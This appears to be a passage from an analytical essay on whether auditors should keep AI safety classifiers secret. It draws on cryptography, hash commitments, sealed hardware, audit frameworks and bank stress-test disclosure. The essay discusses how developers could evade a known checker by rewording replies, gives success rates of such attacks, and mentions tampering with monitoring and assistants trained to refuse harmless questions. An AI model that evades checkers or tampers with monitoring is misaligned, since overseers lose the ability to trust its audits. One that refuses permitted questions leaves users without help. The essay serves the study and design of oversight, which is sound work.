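All three were talking about filters that protect chatbots from their users. A user loses little when a filter blocks a prompt, but an audited developer may lose a contract. If Trager's method worked equally well on an auditor's checker, secrecy would hardly matter, and a developer would gain from using the method unless the penalty for getting caught was more than 19 times the value of a pass. But a good secret checker may let through far fewer attempts, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter the developer.

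Mavroudis's argument fits the history of cryptography, where the most trusted ciphers are public ones that have survived years of attack. Classifiers have a worse record so far, as the attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues on recent defences showed. Publication can help expose such weaknesses, but the auditor benefits only if someone fixes them and the auditor adopts the fixed version. An auditor that freezes its checker so that verdicts stay comparable is still using one with the flaws outsiders have found.

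John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, warned that OpenAI's view of safety could become entrenched if the whole industry adopts standards the company developed. Users of gpt-oss-safeguard write their own policies, which reduces this risk, but the model still interprets them. Publishing the weights lets people study those interpretations, but it also encourages everyone to use the same free model.

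OpenAI had to decide whether releasing a free checker would benefit the world. An auditor can welcome the release and still choose not to rely on that exact model.

### Can a checker's weights serve as a key?

In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and knows how it works. Only the key should have to stay secret, and users should be able to change it easily. Security engineers call this Kerckhoffs's principle. The reason is that many people know a design and it stays in use for years, so it will probably leak, and replacing it is expensive.

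The principle allows an auditor to keep a secret if it works like a key. The auditor could publish the checker's design, its training method and the rule it enforces, and hide only the weights.

A private checker's weights serve as a secret key, but they are much larger and slower to replace than a typical cryptographic key. An AES key can be as short as 128 bits, and a computer can generate a new one instantly. The weights of the 20b gpt-oss-safeguard take up about 110 billion bits. Replacing a private checker takes hours of training, and then the auditor has to measure the new one's error rates.

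A bigger problem is that the wrong cipher key is useless to an attacker, while the wrong checker often isn't. If a blind attempt succeeds with probability t, the secret gives as much protection against a single guess as a key of

b = log₂(1/t) bits

The table applies this to the Gmail results.

| Secret | Chance that a blind attempt succeeds | Equivalent key length |
|---|---|---|
| Key of a 128-bit cipher | 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ | 128 bits |
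| Retrained weights, attacker has one surrogate | 35% | 1.5 bits |
| Retrained weights, attacker has many surrogates | about 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Weights trained on scrambled files, attacker has 512 surrogates | about 20% | 2.3 bits |

Even Gmail's scrambling, which uses a real AES key, adds little by this measure, because some edits fool the classifier whatever the key.

A short key can still be useful if wrong guesses are limited or penalized. The four-digit PIN of a bank card has only about 13 bits, but it works because the machine blocks the card after a few wrong tries. Someone attacking a cipher can test billions of keys in private, while a developer trying to evade a secret checker risks a penalty with every attempt. If attempts succeed 35% of the time, a penalty of just over half the gain is enough to deter the developer, but at 90% the penalty has to be nine times the gain.

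An auditor can apply Kerckhoffs's principle by testing its checker against an attacker who knows everything except the weights, as Nasr and colleagues did for Gmail. The auditor may still keep the parent model's name secret, but shouldn't depend on that secrecy. Publishing the general design may do little harm. In the game that Fenaux and colleagues studied, revealing the kind of classifier in use raised the error rate by about one percentage point at most.

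The auditor can hide the policy's phrasing but not the rule itself, because the developer has to know the rule to follow it. The phrasing can be replaced like a secret key, since the auditor can rewrite it in minutes. But a reply prepared for one phrasing will probably often pass under another, because the checker is making the same judgement in both cases.

### Ways to inspect a secret checker

An auditor who keeps the weights secret can still let outsiders verify some things about the checker.

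| Arrangement | What outsiders can verify | Whom they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a hash now and the weights on retirement | That the checker stayed the same and, eventually, each verdict | The auditor, until the release |
| Let an accredited inspector test it | Only that an inspection took place | The inspector and whoever accredits it |
| Run it in sealed hardware | Which program and weights produced a verdict | The chip's maker and whoever tested the weights |
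| Publish a separate model | The training method and the public model | The auditor, about how similar the two models are |

**Hash commitments.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same one. The auditor uses such a function to compute a commitment,

com = Commit(m; ρ)

where m is the checker's weights and ρ is a random number. It publishes com and keeps m and ρ secret. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists two properties that a commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that com reveals nothing about m, and binding, so that nobody can later pass off different weights as the originals. When the auditor retires the checker, it publishes m and ρ, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

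The random number is essential for rotation. If the auditor drew one of ten public checkers and published a plain hash of its weights, a developer could hash its own copies of all ten and see which one matched. Hashing the weights together with a long random number prevents this.

The auditor must also commit to a checker before it sees the developer's replies. Otherwise, an auditor that wanted to please a client could try several checkers and commit to the most lenient. A company has a similar opportunity in the certification process that *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes, because it sees the audit data before it commits to its model.

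After the release, outsiders can rerun a sample of the verdicts. If the auditor falsified 1% of them, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Borderline verdicts can change on a rerun even if nobody falsified them, so the outsiders should look at the scores too.

The delay is a serious drawback. If the auditor retires its checker after a year, someone who suspects a fault in January has to wait until December to examine the weights. The released weights also help the developer prepare for the next checker, so the auditor should build that one from a different parent model and different training data, as with rotation.

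Cryptographic proofs can remove the wait, at least for confirming which weights produced a score. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that runs a private reward model (a model used to score outputs during training). The provider registers a commitment to the weights and supplies a proof with each score, so an auditor can verify that the score came from those weights without seeing or running them. This appears to be the published design closest to a committed checker.

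Other researchers have looked for cheaper checks. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), whoever runs the model commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks that each value on it satisfies

aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

where the aᵢ are values from the previous layer, the wᵢⱼ are weights and φ is a fixed function. One path covers only a small part of the calculation, so a single check could miss a falsehood elsewhere. The method also assumes that the commitment to the weights was correct from the start.

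*IMMACULATE* (2026) combines a published hash with audits of randomly chosen responses. It requires the provider to store about 1 kilobyte per token, or about 300 megabytes for 1,000 responses of 300 tokens each.

None of these proofs shows that a checker is any good. A checker that passes everything can have a perfectly valid commitment.

An accredited inspector with access to the weights could measure the checker's quality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies and gives its own loose cost estimates.

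| Level | Length and access | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months; queries and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to internals, documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Long-running concealment and problems in areas not sampled |
| 3. High | Years; all weights, and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
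| 4. Very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade verification |

Auditors have already piloted the first level. Brundage and colleagues thought the second could be ready by mid-2026 and the top two possibly during 2027, if companies and governments invested enough.

Auditing a checker under this framework should be much less work than auditing a company, since it mainly involves one set of weights, one policy and one collection of training examples. White-box access belongs to the framework's third level, but an inspector with that access to a single checker could probably measure its error rates, look for inherited weaknesses and test for favouritism within weeks. A published commitment would then show that the auditor used the same weights in the real audit.

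Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the most capable AI systems, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want audit procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, but they also want to keep audit criteria from being gamed. Publishing a checker's weights would make the audit more transparent and reproducible but also easier to game. Inspecting the checker without publishing its weights is a way to pursue both aims.

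The public then has to trust the inspector. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees US accounting firms. At the third level, they would also require funding to come from someone other than the audited company. But inspectors can leak secrets too. If each person has a 2% yearly risk of leaking, as assumed for rotation, adding five inspectors to a team of five raises the yearly risk of a leak from about 10% to 18%.

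Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents are hidden even from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement identifying the exact program it ran. An auditor and a developer could agree on a checker and a policy, run the checker on the developer's confidential replies inside the protected area, and receive only the verdicts. Engineers have built prototypes that run open-weight models this way.

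Sealed hardware keeps the replies confidential and proves that nobody altered the checker, but it doesn't stop the developer from practising beforehand how to evade it. A developer who insists on examining the checker before agreeing to it can also practise on a copy. To prevent that, the auditor would have to load secret weights.

If the checker's weights are secret, the developer has to worry that the auditor trained it to flag harmless replies whenever a conversation mentions a certain customer, which would tell the auditor something it had no right to know. The two sides can limit this by releasing only the number of flags. Both also have to trust the maker of the secure chip that runs the checker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips.

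Sealed hardware could also document how the auditor made a private fine-tune. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a cloud provider publishes a hash of its base model before signing any fine-tuning contract. The hardware then checks parts of the training calculation against neighbouring parts, in a chain that leads back to the base model and the client's data. A similar record for a checker could show that nobody had added training examples to make it lenient towards a particular company.

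**A developer can publish one model and run a separate, private one.** Google does this with Magika, publishing one version and running another in Gmail. This is the only one of the four arrangements with a clear example in large-scale use, though Magika identifies file types and doesn't judge an AI system's outputs. Outsiders can find faults in the public model, but they have to trust Google that the private one is similar.

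Critics mainly want the public and private checkers to agree on ordinary inputs, while attackers benefit when both respond the same way to adversarial changes. Similarity unpairing, the defence that Hong and colleagues tested, separated these two kinds of similarity fairly well on small images. If that worked for text, critics could study a public checker and discover, for example, that it often flags harmless replies in Spanish, without learning much about how to evade the private version. The auditor would still need an inspector to confirm that the private version had the same fault.

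### How bank regulators handled the same choice

Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. The results help determine how much capital each bank must have. For years the Fed published only broad descriptions of its models. In 2016, Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, said that full disclosure would let banks take risks in areas the models measured badly.

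Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed when such secrecy makes sense. In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and knows better than the regulator what the risky one would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a noisy estimate, and passes a bank that holds the risky asset if the estimate is above a set mark. Let P be the chance of passing, u the bank's gain from holding the asset and c its loss from failing the test. If the estimate is secret, the bank takes the risk when

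P·u > (1 − P)·c, which rearranges to P > c/(u + c)

This is the same rule as e > L/(G + L) for an audited developer. If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether it will pass, and it takes the risk whenever it will pass, even if it knows the asset is bad.

Their example has a safe asset that pays $1 and a risky one that pays $2 in normal times. Suppose a crisis has a 25% chance of happening and cuts the risky asset's payout to $0.40. The bank's expected gain over the safe asset is 0.75 × $2 + 0.25 × $0.40 − $1 = $0.60. If a crisis also costs society $2.40, the expected social cost is 0.25 × $2.40 = $0.60, so society breaks even. If failing the test costs the bank $0.60, the bank takes the risk only if its chance of passing is above 50%. The regulator can set the pass mark so that this borderline asset passes half the time. The bank will then avoid worse assets, which pass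 less often, and hold better ones.

With a stricter mark, the bank would also avoid some assets that are good for society. Similarly, a developer afraid of a secret checker might train the bank's assistant to refuse harmless questions about savings accounts. Leitner and Williams found that if the regulator can set the mark freely, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure, because an easier test keeps the bank from being too cautious. The equivalent for an auditor would be to raise the score at which the checker flags a reply, though more accidental violations would then pass.

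Partial disclosure can be better still. If banks have a strong appetite for risk, telling them only whether the estimate is high or low may help, since a low estimate discourages them from trying. An auditor could similarly warn that replies naming a fund are likely to be flagged. In the Journal of Finance version, Leitner and Williams (2023) add that some disclosure may also be best when capital shortfalls aren't very costly.

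Full disclosure is better than full secrecy if the regulator must apply the same threshold to very different banks. This could matter for an auditor who uses one checker and one threshold for many developers.

The model probably understates the harm from publishing a checker, because the bank in the model can choose whether to hold an asset but can't change the asset's value, whereas a developer can reword a bad reply until it passes with almost no effort.

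In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Federal Reserve proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its 21 models and to invite comments on major changes. It expected this to increase confidence in the test's fairness, bring in suggestions for improving the models, help banks plan, and help investors better judge each bank's risks.

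Governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025), he predicted that banks would buy assets whose risks the models underestimate and make temporary adjustments to look safer. He also expected a "model monoculture", in which banks neglect their own risk management and concentrate in the same assets. He complained that the proposal acknowledged an increase in gaming but didn't estimate its effect on capital, and pointed out that nobody can take back a published model.

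Barr also thought that public comments would weaken the test, because banks would object to whatever raised their requirements and ignore whatever lowered them. AI developers have the same incentive to contest flags and keep quiet about wrong passes, so an auditor that adjusts its checker in response to complaints will tend to make it more lenient. Researchers and customers could partly offset this by reporting wrong passes if they had access to the checker.

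Barr gave the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the US government rescued in 2008. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*, he said their stress tests had become formulaic and missed growing risks.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had warned about. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Federal Reserve finalised the changes on 30 September by a vote of 6 to 1. 鲍, in the Chinese financial news article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, reports that the final rules largely match the proposal and that the central bank expects them to halve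 the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the overall level. It is too early to tell whether banks will game the published models. All the large banks passed the 2026 test, but they had also passed the previous one.

Part of the pressure for disclosure came from a December 2024 lawsuit, in which groups representing large banks argued that the Federal Reserve couldn't use the tests to set binding requirements without first giving the public a chance to comment. A secret checker could face the same objection if a regulator used it to impose fines. Secrecy deters evasion only if the penalty is substantial, but a larger penalty gives the developer a stronger case for seeing the evidence. A private auditor has more freedom, because the developer can agree in the contract to a secret checker, an independent inspector and an appeal to human experts.
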